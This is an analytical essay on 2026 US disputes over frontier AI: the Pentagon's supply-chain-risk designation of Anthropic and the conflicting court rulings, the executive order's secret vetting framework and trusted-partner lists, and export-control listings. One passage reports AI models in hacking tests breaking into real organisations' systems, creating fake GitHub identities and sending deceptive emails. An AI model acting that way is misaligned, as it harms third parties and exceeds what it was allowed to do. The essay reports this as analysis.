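| Outcome for Anthropic | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2 to 1, on 25 September 2026 |

Under both statutes, the official must find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic had to sue in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit can hear a challenge under section 4713.

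The ban that Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February went well beyond section 3252, which gives the Defense Secretary no power over other agencies or a contractor's unrelated business. Lin illustrated the ban's breadth in March, in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* (2026). Under it, the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a company with a Claude chatbot for customer service could not have been a defence contractor. Mayer Brown (2026) advised clients that month that the relevant contract clauses apply only to work on covered defence contracts. Justice Department lawyers conceded much the same in Lin's court, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They said a contractor could keep using Claude for other clients, and even use it as a tool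 to write software for a national security system.

### What was Anthropic supposed to do?

The written case against Anthropic was essentially Michael's four-page memorandum. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would depend on a "black box" under the control of a "hostile party".

Anthropic showed that once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type. It cannot patch the model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone relies on it. The government offered no evidence against this account and conceded that Claude is technically no riskier than any other company's model.

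Lin concluded that the only justification left was "trust". According to the memorandum, Anthropic's risk level rose partly because the company had been dealing with the department "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no articulable reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She also noted that in April, after the designation, the government and Anthropic were discussing how agencies could use the company's new Mythos model.

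The D.C. Circuit was more concerned about future versions of Claude. Anthropic trains values and refusals into each new version, and the Pentagon cannot rely indefinitely on old systems "trapped in amber", in the court's words, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news blog's account of the ruling. The judges also relied on the fact that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports in the record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The D.C. Circuit found that the dispute over the operation left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

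Both incidents look less serious in Lin's ruling. The refusals that the government's lawyers repeatedly cited in her court happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation abroad. The government can fairly reply that an assurance about one operation does not cover later ones.

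The point about future versions is true of every AI developer, since they all train their next model. Anthropic differed by openly insisting on two limits that the Pentagon had rejected. If that insistence is the risk, the risk comes from a disagreement with an honest company, and the legal question is whether the statutes cover such a disagreement.

### Does motive matter?

Section 3252 requires "an adversary", and Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions on that narrower text, but it disagreed about what Congress meant in 2018.

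Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. The statute, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade group, reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". On these definitions, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating its design so as to deny a function. The majority was willing to assume that Anthropic does this "with noble intentions".

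At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reports in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*. In her dissent, she argued that because "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", it means a similar act, one that is intentionally subversive and carried out by deception. She concluded that Congress meant to reach "nefarious actors", not a contractor that honestly enforces a restriction the government dislikes.

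The text partly supports each side. The 2018 statute uses "any person" and "manipulate" where the older one uses "an adversary" and "subvert", and courts usually assume that Congress changes its words for a reason. The list also includes "extract data", which does not imply blame. But "otherwise" ties "manipulate" to the verbs before it, and if "manipulate" covered any skilful control of a product, the rest of the list would be nearly redundant. Henderson also drew on the law's legislative history. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind contradict the majority's dictionary-based reading.

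The phrase "any person" may not help the government as much as it seems to. It shows that an American can be a supply-chain risk, which nobody in the case needed to deny. An American engineer who takes money to hide a back door in a radar system is clearly a danger. But the phrase doesn't define what someone has to do to the system to count as a risk.

### A supplier with a limit in its contract

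An invented case shows what follows from each reading. Tern Navigation sells the Army software that plans routes for supply trucks. The contract, which the Army signs, forbids using the software to steer armed vehicles because Tern has never tested it for that. The software also does not run on any vehicle that the Army has registered as armed. Two years later, a new commander wants to use it in armed vehicles, and Tern says no.

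Under the majority's reading, Tern fits the definition because it controls how its program operates and the program declines a function that the customer wants. Tern's reason for the limit and the Army's signature on the contract make no difference. Tern would have to rely on the statute's other requirements, that exclusion be necessary and that no less intrusive measure be reasonably available. These could protect it if a court applied them strictly, but in Anthropic's case the majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining how each contractor used Claude.

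Tern is not a supply-chain risk on Henderson's reading, because it has deceived nobody. The Army can renegotiate or buy from someone else. If Tern had hidden the cut-off and planned to trigger it during a campaign it opposed, Tern would be a supply-chain risk on both readings.

Henderson's reading is harder to defend when a supplier openly does something drastic. Suppose Tern announces in the middle of a war that its next update will not work in one country, because its owners oppose the fighting there. Tern has deceived no one, but the trucks may stop just as they would if a foreign agent had tampered with them. The majority's reading would let the Army use section 4713, but Henderson's would not. The Army would then have to sue under the contract, keep the old version running, find a replacement or try the Defense Production Act, and some of these take too long during a war.

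The majority's reading closes that gap but creates a serious problem, because a great deal of ordinary software is built to block some uses. Programs lock when a customer has more users than it paid for, and medical devices block doses above a set limit. If motive and openness are irrelevant, almost any technology supplier to the government meets the definition, and officials decide which of them to treat as a threat. Henderson pointed out that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk a designation of its own. Her reading seems the better way to resolve an ambiguous text, because it denies the government only one of several tools in a rare emergency, while the majority's leaves ordinary suppliers exposed to designation all the time.

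The majority's legal test does not require blame, and the court did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith. But people hear the resulting label, "supply-chain risk," as an accusation, because the government has typically applied it to companies from countries it regards as adversaries. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the judges that the declaration damages the company's reputation, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

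### A private veto, or a vendor to replace

The government has a stronger case than the one in its memorandum. The defence secretary answers to an elected president and to Congress, while nobody elected Amodei. If the law permits an operation, a private company should not be able to stop it, and a commander should not have to wonder whether software will refuse an order. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company, in real time, to get an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but no army would want to depend on calling a company for permission.

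Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes a careful version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He agrees with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security", and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin underrated the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer also filed the only outside brief in the D.C. Circuit that supported the government. Fifteen supported Anthropic, including briefs from 149 former judges, from employees of OpenAI and Google, and from Rozenshtein, the law professor who analysed the June order.

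The obvious reply is that the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier. Dunbar said so in court, Lin wrote that no one disputed the department's freedom to choose its supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observes that the department bypassed the ordinary procurement channels and used a statute it rarely invokes.

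Switching would have taken more than ending one agreement, because Claude was also inside products that other contractors had built. This is the strongest practical argument for a designation, and is why the majority accepted a clean break. But government lawyers told Lin that the Pentagon could tell contractors not to use Claude, even as a tool for writing software, without relying on the section 3252 designation. If a contract term can keep Claude out of sensitive work, the Pentagon had a less intrusive measure available. Lin found nothing in the record showing which alternatives the department had considered before using section 3252.

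The argument about a private veto gives the Pentagon a reason to refuse software with limits it cannot accept, and to make its contractors refuse it too. But it doesn't show that the company offering the software is a security threat. A company has a veto only while the customer has to keep buying, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon stop using its software.

### Was it punishment for speaking out?

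The courts disagree most sharply over the First Amendment, which bars the government from punishing people for protected speech. Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them, while the D.C. majority found no link between the criticism and the government's actions.

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning, which relies on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a large contract anyway. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating, acting only after Anthropic had turned down the clause. The majority read Hegseth's post as mainly about the contract, although it mocked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric",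 and thought such language was a poor guide to whether an action is lawful. Henderson did not decide the question, because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

The chronology is good evidence of what set off the break, since the Pentagon would probably have acted sooner if criticism alone had been enough. It is much weaker evidence of why the response was so severe. A refused contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, but not why a defence contractor should have to give up a customer-service chatbot. Lin was judging those wider measures as well, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion under section 4713, so the rulings conflict less than they first appear to. Michael's complaint about the press is still hard to reconcile with the majority's view, because if speech played no part, the complaint had no place in an assessment of the risk.

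### A hearing after the verdict

Section 4713 normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond before the agency acts. Hegseth skipped this step by declaring the matter urgent. The Pentagon sent its reasons on 19 March, Anthropic answered them, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to change the decision. The majority held that any error was harmless, because Anthropic had by then made its case and lost. It also held that the Constitution allowed the hearing to come afterwards, given the need to move quickly. Under the other statute, Lin found that officials had not shown the matter was urgent, and that the procedural errors, which they conceded, had caused harm.

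The majority reasonably doubts that a response from Anthropic in February would have changed Hegseth's mind, since he had the company's full response in June and was not persuaded. But he had called the decision final before the process began, so Anthropic had to persuade him to reverse himself in public. An earlier exchange could at least have corrected the claim that Anthropic could intervene in a running model, before the label damaged the company. The Pentagon also gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude. Replacing software takes time, but if the department could accept the risk for six months, it could probably have taken a week to hear Anthropic first.

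In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, though it agreed to hear the case quickly. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

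### Where the cases stand

Lin's August ruling gave Anthropic a permanent injunction and struck down the designation under section 3252, as Gellis and Masnick (2026) report in *supply chain risk*. The ruling did not bring Claude back to the Pentagon, because the designation under section 4713 is still in force.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company mainly argues that, without a requirement of hostility or bad motive, the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, and gives other officials the same power. Anthropic also disputes the majority's finding on speech and its treatment of the missing notice as harmless. It argues that an American company now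 gets less procedural protection than an alleged foreign terrorist organisation, since the court's precedents normally require notice before a national security designation.

As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably take it. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. These cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but they are weak evidence for the prediction because full courts turn down most rehearing requests. If this request fails, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

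## Who chooses the trusted partners?

The Pentagon's label named one company and left other suppliers alone. A list of trusted partners instead names the few who may use a model, and everyone else has to wait, although nobody has accused them of anything. People left off such a list also find it harder to object. Anthropic could sue because Hegseth had made a decision about it, but a small security firm that never appears on a list may not even know whether anyone considered it.

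AI companies drew up the first of these lists themselves. During 2026 the White House took over at least part of the job.

### The companies' own lists

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, could independently exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications. *U.S. to evaluate upcoming models* reports that Anthropic shared the model with 50 organisations, which used it to find and patch flaws in their software. This was the start of Project Glasswing. OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak, for its own cyber model.

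Early access is meant to give defenders a head start. If the people who maintain a widely used operating system get the model a few months before criminals have anything like it, they can fix the worst flaws in time. So it makes sense to begin with the makers of software that many people depend on, which mostly means large companies. But the same reasoning sets no clear limit on who else should get access, since the firm that maintains a county hospital's computers protects people too.

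Since February 2026, OpenAI has let individual security workers verify their identity to get fewer refusals on cyber requests. Identity checks make misuse easier to trace, and criminals who have a choice of models will probably avoid one that requires ID, but the checks can't show what a user intends.

Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve any business that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell its products, including China. The rule applies wherever the business operates. Anthropic argued that governments such as China's can force companies under their control to hand over data or help the intelligence services. Because the rule is published, a company can check its ownership and know whether it is excluded. But exclusion depends only on ownership, so a Singapore software company that is 51% owned by a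 Chinese company loses access however well it behaves.

An applicant whom an AI company refuses has little recourse. American law mostly lets businesses choose their customers, apart from rules on discrimination and competition, so the applicant can ask the company to reconsider, or try a competitor. Trying a competitor is a real option as long as Anthropic and OpenAI decide separately. If one government office has to approve both companies' lists, an applicant it refuses can't get access from either.

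While Mythos was still a preview, White House officials opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organisations access to it. They cited national security, and they also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government. The doubt about computing power would apply even if none of the 70 organisations were bad actors, because it was about whether the government itself could use the model when it needed to.

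### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump had planned to sign a broader order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after prominent technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). On 2 June he signed the narrower version, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Section 3 contains most of what matters for access.

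Section 3(a) gives officials 60 days to develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model is covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Because the tests cover only hacking, a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws would not be covered.

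The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls this a significant choice because it has an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial AI. The choice makes practical sense, since the NSA employs people who find and exploit software flaws and can tell whether a model does anything new. But the agency also breaks into foreign networks, so it has reasons beyond protecting the public to want early access to models that find flaws. In August its deputy director said that the agency wants access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part, as DiMolfetta reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

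Section 3(b) required officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. These are the 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", although news reports usually describe them as the 30 days before public release. The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner too, and it is the first to get access. The public gets access after the remaining partners, and the order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model first.

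The developer can also "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". The stated aims are secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. In section 2, Trump told officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This is the closest the text comes to a criterion for choosing partners, and it doesn't specify who prevails when a developer wants a partner and officials don't.

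Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), repeats the point. However, the clause limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have by law. Ten days later, Commerce used one of those powers, export control, against Fable and Mythos without contradicting the order. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who thought officials had made the voluntary scheme compulsory would need to sue under some other law.

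### GPT-5.6 and its first customers

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model to about 20 partners instead, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (2026).

It is not clear who chose the 20 partners. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had shared their participation with the government, which sounds as though it only notified officials. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). The Associated Press also described the customers as approved by the administration in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to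 Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Altman's version is probably closer to what happened, because he had less need to be diplomatic with his own staff.

OpenAI cooperated, but said publicly that it did not want government control of access to become "the long-term default". It had good reason not to risk refusing, because Fable was still offline when OpenAI launched the preview.

Officials did not yet have a framework to apply. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing dated 9 July, lists the definition of a covered frontier model as still due by 1 August. On 8 July, the administration had reportedly given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. So the government had asked for a delay, vetted the first users and cleared the model for the public before anyone had settled which models the scheme covered. OpenAI had been in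 daily technical talks with officials but did not know what they were discussing with Anthropic, its main rival, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

In the government's favour, only twelve days passed between the limited launch and the reported approval, far fewer than the 30 days the order allows for the government's review alone.

### Gold Eagle

In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the most powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the Glasswing and Daybreak lists would now need explicit government approval. The approvals would go through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched the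 same week. Quartz (2026) gives a similar summary.

Gold Eagle looks like the clearinghouse that Trump called for in section 2(d) of the order. That section makes it responsible for coordinating the search for software flaws, confirming them and distributing patches, but not for deciding who may use a model. An office that knows which flaws are still open also knows which organisations most need help, so it could usefully advise the companies on who should get access. But the companies would still decide, whereas CNBC's sources described something much closer to a veto.

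A White House official denied this to CNBC, saying that companies take part voluntarily and that the government does not approve releases. The denial is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement that officials had approved Fable, unless the official meant only that no law requires approval. CNBC's sources were anonymous, and its account of Gold Eagle's role seems to rest on one of them. But Altman described the same practice to his staff in June, which makes the report more believable.

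### A finished framework that nobody may read

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline". The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that those companies agreed to the arrangement, though one of its sources said that only a handful were present.

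The public knows about the framework's contents only from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). They said that a covered frontier model is one that is closed-source (the developer keeps the weights to itself), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework reportedly doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

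This differs from the June order, which used a measured level of hacking ability as the test. "National security risks" could include biology, or almost anything else. What counts as "state-of-the-art" changes over time, so a model covered in August could no longer qualify by Christmas without having become any safer. The classified benchmark may make these terms precise for those who can see it, but a company outside the process cannot tell whether its next model will qualify. Axios' sources did expect many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework.

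Other reported terms are stricter than the word "voluntary" suggests. During the 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log in detail who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials also asked for models as close to launch as possible. Nolan points out that the limit on employees would cover what companies do with unreleased models, which earlier proposals for regulation had tended to miss.

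That had become a practical concern. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. In OpenAI's case, an unreleased model was partly responsible. Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its July tests of models' hacking skills. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off key safeguards, so the tests don't show how the models behave for ordinary customers.

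These incidents are a strong argument for letting outsiders examine a model early, but a much weaker one for letting the government control the customer list. In all of them, the trouble came from the model itself during testing, so vetting customers would not have prevented it.

### The exemption for open models

The framework does not cover models whose weights anyone can download, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. According to Axios' sources, the framework explicitly rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after their release.

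Exempting open models seems backwards at first. Nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release is most useful for an open model. The exemption also covers the models that worry Washington most, the Chinese releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

There are still reasons to leave out open models. A Chinese company is unlikely to give the NSA its unreleased model for a month, so including open models would mostly have slowed down American developers. A list of trusted partners also makes little sense for a model that everyone will soon be able to download. Hoefer told Axios that the framework is "a pre-release cooperation mechanism" and that the administration is still negotiating separately over restrictions on the use of Chinese models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). If that is right, critics are faulting the framework for missing Chinese models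 when officials never intended it to cover them. But Hoefer's account doesn't explain why a powerful American open model should be exempt from review before release.

American companies that publish their weights do not all welcome the exemption. Some people told Nolan that it would help companies trying to catch up by leaving them fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model at all. A hospital's purchasing department might well treat a federal review as a mark of quality, and an exempt developer that can't get one would then lose sales.

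### Is it licensing in all but name?

Critics on the left and right soon accused the administration of, in effect, licensing frontier models. On 15 June, three days after the order against Fable, an article in Insurance Journal (2026) pointed out that Trump's executive order had disclaimed creating a licensing regime, and that the administration "has moved to do exactly that". The Center for American Progress, on the left, argues that clearing GPT-5.6 for release formalised government approval for the public release of frontier models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, on the free-market right, complained to Nolan of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that he expects to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

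Some of the president's allies are uneasy too. David Sacks had defended the action against Anthropic in mid-June. After the request to OpenAI two weeks later, he warned that the country would deviate from its strategy of promoting innovation "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, and Sacks wrote that other countries "won't play by our rules". He objects to the harm done by making American customers wait, and that objection would also apply to a fair and open licensing system.

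A licence normally means that an activity is illegal until an official permits it. By that standard the White House is right, because no law barred OpenAI from selling GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, and the executive order contains no penalty for a developer who declines to take part.

Only one case suggests what might have happened if OpenAI had gone ahead anyway. Anthropic kept Fable running when officials asked it to take the model down, and Lutnick's letter arrived the same day. One case does not establish a policy, and the government says it acted because of a particular flaw. But a developer's lawyers have to plan for the possibility that the government would do the same again, and in June Ropes & Gray had already warned that the voluntary steps "could harden into de facto compliance expectations".

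"De facto licensing" fairly describes the summer of 2026 for the two companies with the most capable models, but it is an exaggeration for the rest of the industry, since most developers fall outside the scheme. The term also makes the government's process sound fairer than it was, because licensing systems usually come with published criteria, a deadline, written reasons for a refusal and some way to appeal. OpenAI had to get something close to a licence without any of these protections. The disclaimer in section 3(c) makes them harder to demand, because officials can answer that there is no licence to refuse.

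### What the secrecy protects

The White House declined to comment on its decision not to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), but the security argument for secrecy is easy to infer. If the NSA published its tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn which forms of attack worry the agency most. Hackers could use a public list of partners to choose their targets. That danger is real, since outsiders had already gained access to the restricted Mythos model in April. Developers also need assurance that competitors won't read about their unreleased products.

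These are reasons to keep the tests secret, and perhaps the partners' names, but not to hide the definition of a covered model, the conditions for becoming a partner or the time limit for an answer. The US government already makes a similar distinction for security clearances. It publishes the guidelines for deciding who may hold one, keeps applicants' files private and lets people appeal against a refusal. Trump's executive order classified only the benchmarking process. It did not require officials to publish the framework or to keep it secret.

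Secrecy also helps the companies that took part in the discussions, because they know how the review works and can plan a launch around it, while a smaller rival has to guess. Stan makes this point in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) and reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the text published. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, wrote of the framework, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill on the subject, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it.

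The public has also lost a source of independent information. Officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing reports on the models it reviews while the government implements the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal. Without such reports, outsiders depend on the companies to relay the government testers' findings, as they already did for CAISI's favourable view of Fable's safeguards. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' October proposals for strengthening the order, objected to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

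### Who qualifies?

The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that by September trusted-partner membership was possibly one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, and that people outside the administration were confused about the programme. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

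Suppose a four-person firm in Ohio checks software for rural hospitals. Its clients are the kind of organisation that Trump named in the order, but the firm itself is not a hospital, and it is too small for OpenAI's sales team to have noticed. It could write to OpenAI, the NSA or Gold Eagle, but it doesn't know which of them decides. If nobody replies, it can't tell whether somebody judged it a risk, thought it unimportant or never opened the letter. Meanwhile, even if everyone has acted in good faith, a large competitor that made the list can offer the same hospitals a better service.

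In August, Axios' sources also did not know whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. When Axios asked the European Union and Britain about the framework, the EU declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

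## How are countries and their companies sorted into friends and adversaries?

The June order treated Canada and North Korea alike, but American officials usually distinguish between foreign countries. They keep a list of hostile governments, a list of suspect companies and several groupings of countries for export licences. Different departments write these for different purposes, so a country can be acceptable under one but not another.

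### How a government becomes a "foreign adversary"

The Commerce Secretary decides which governments are "foreign adversaries". Under *Determination of foreign adversaries* in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations, the test is whether a foreign government or person has engaged in "a long-term pattern or serious instances of conduct" significantly adverse to US national security or the safety of Americans. In August 2026 the list had six entries: China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Nicolás Maduro. The list named Maduro rather than Venezuela, and he was still on it seven months after American forces captured him.

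Because this test concerns what a government has already done, it ought to rest on firmer evidence than a forecast. But the regulation doesn't describe what any of the six did. It only names the kinds of source the Secretary uses, such as the National Security Strategy and the intelligence agencies' threat assessments, which come from the same executive branch. The Secretary can change the list without advance notice or public comment, and a change takes effect as soon as the Federal Register publishes it.

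Commerce's list applies only to the rules that let it review and block deals in information and communications technology. The Attorney General keeps a separate list, set out in the eCFR's *Determination of countries of concern*, for access to large collections of Americans' personal data. The test for that list is almost the same, but it also requires a significant risk that the country's government will exploit such data, and the Secretaries of State and Commerce must agree. The Attorney General's list names Venezuela, whereas Commerce's names Maduro.

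For exports, BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. China is in group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo.

### Ranking the rest of the world

A country can be neither an adversary nor a trusted friend. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers that determined how freely they could buy advanced AI chips. The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, France and Japan, could buy them with few limits. China, Russia and the other embargoed countries could get almost none. The remaining countries, well over a hundred, faced caps on how much computing power they could import. This middle tier included India, Israel, Singapore and even Poland, which the United States is bound by treaty to defend.

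Officials worried that chips sold to middle-tier countries would be sent on to China, or that Chinese companies would rent them without moving them. A friendly country such as Poland could therefore be placed in the middle tier, because the ranking reflected how far officials trusted a country to keep chips from China and its companies and had little to do with whether the country itself was hostile. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, the Commerce Department said the tiers would have damaged relations with dozens of countries.

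Eighteen months later, the department brought back part of the idea. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule on remote computing also restored licence requirements for advanced chips going to three existing country groups. The department extended those requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, meaning that goods end up with someone who is not allowed to have them. Buyers headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption if the exporter reports the deal. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia may therefore be able to buy chips without a licence when a Malaysian-owned one cannot.

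BIS itself may not have made that judgement about Malaysia. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual disclosure for an agency to make about its own regulation.

### How a company gets onto the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and individuals who cannot receive specified American goods, software or technology unless the sender has a licence. BIS can list anyone it reasonably believes to be involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. It can also list anyone who poses "a significant risk of being or becoming involved" in them, so a company can be listed for something it hasn't done. The activities don't have to involve American products, as BIS (2008) explained when it widened the grounds for listing.

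The End-User Review Committee makes the decision. Commerce chairs it, and the other members come from the State, Defense and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury. Any member agency can propose a name, and the committee normally votes within 30 days. Under BIS rules, the committee can add a name by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove or change one.

Suppose the four regular members vote on a Chinese robotics company. Commerce, Defense and Energy want to list it and State objects, so the company goes on the list. Two years later, State, Commerce and Energy all think the listing was a mistake, but Defense can keep the company on the list by voting against removal. An agency that loses a vote can take the dispute to two higher committees and then to the president, but the company cannot.

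One reason to make removal harder is that an agency may know something it cannot fully share. Another is that technology is difficult to get back once it reaches the wrong buyer. But the same rule also protects weak listings, and an agency that proposed a name has some interest in not admitting an error.

A listed company can ask in writing to be removed and send supporting information. The committee's reply must state its decision and that it is final, but doesn't have to give reasons. The company can't appeal through Commerce's ordinary process. The committee must also review the list regularly to check whether the grounds for each entry still apply.

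The committee can also send a party an is-informed letter instead of publishing a change to the list. Lutnick sent Anthropic this kind of letter in June without interagency review.

### How much Commerce explains

Commerce publishes the names, the licence terms and usually a short statement of reasons. BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025) added 70 organisations, 42 of them in China. Its summary gives only the government's finding that all 70 were working against American security or foreign policy. That finding nearly repeats the legal test, so a company can learn little from it about what it did.

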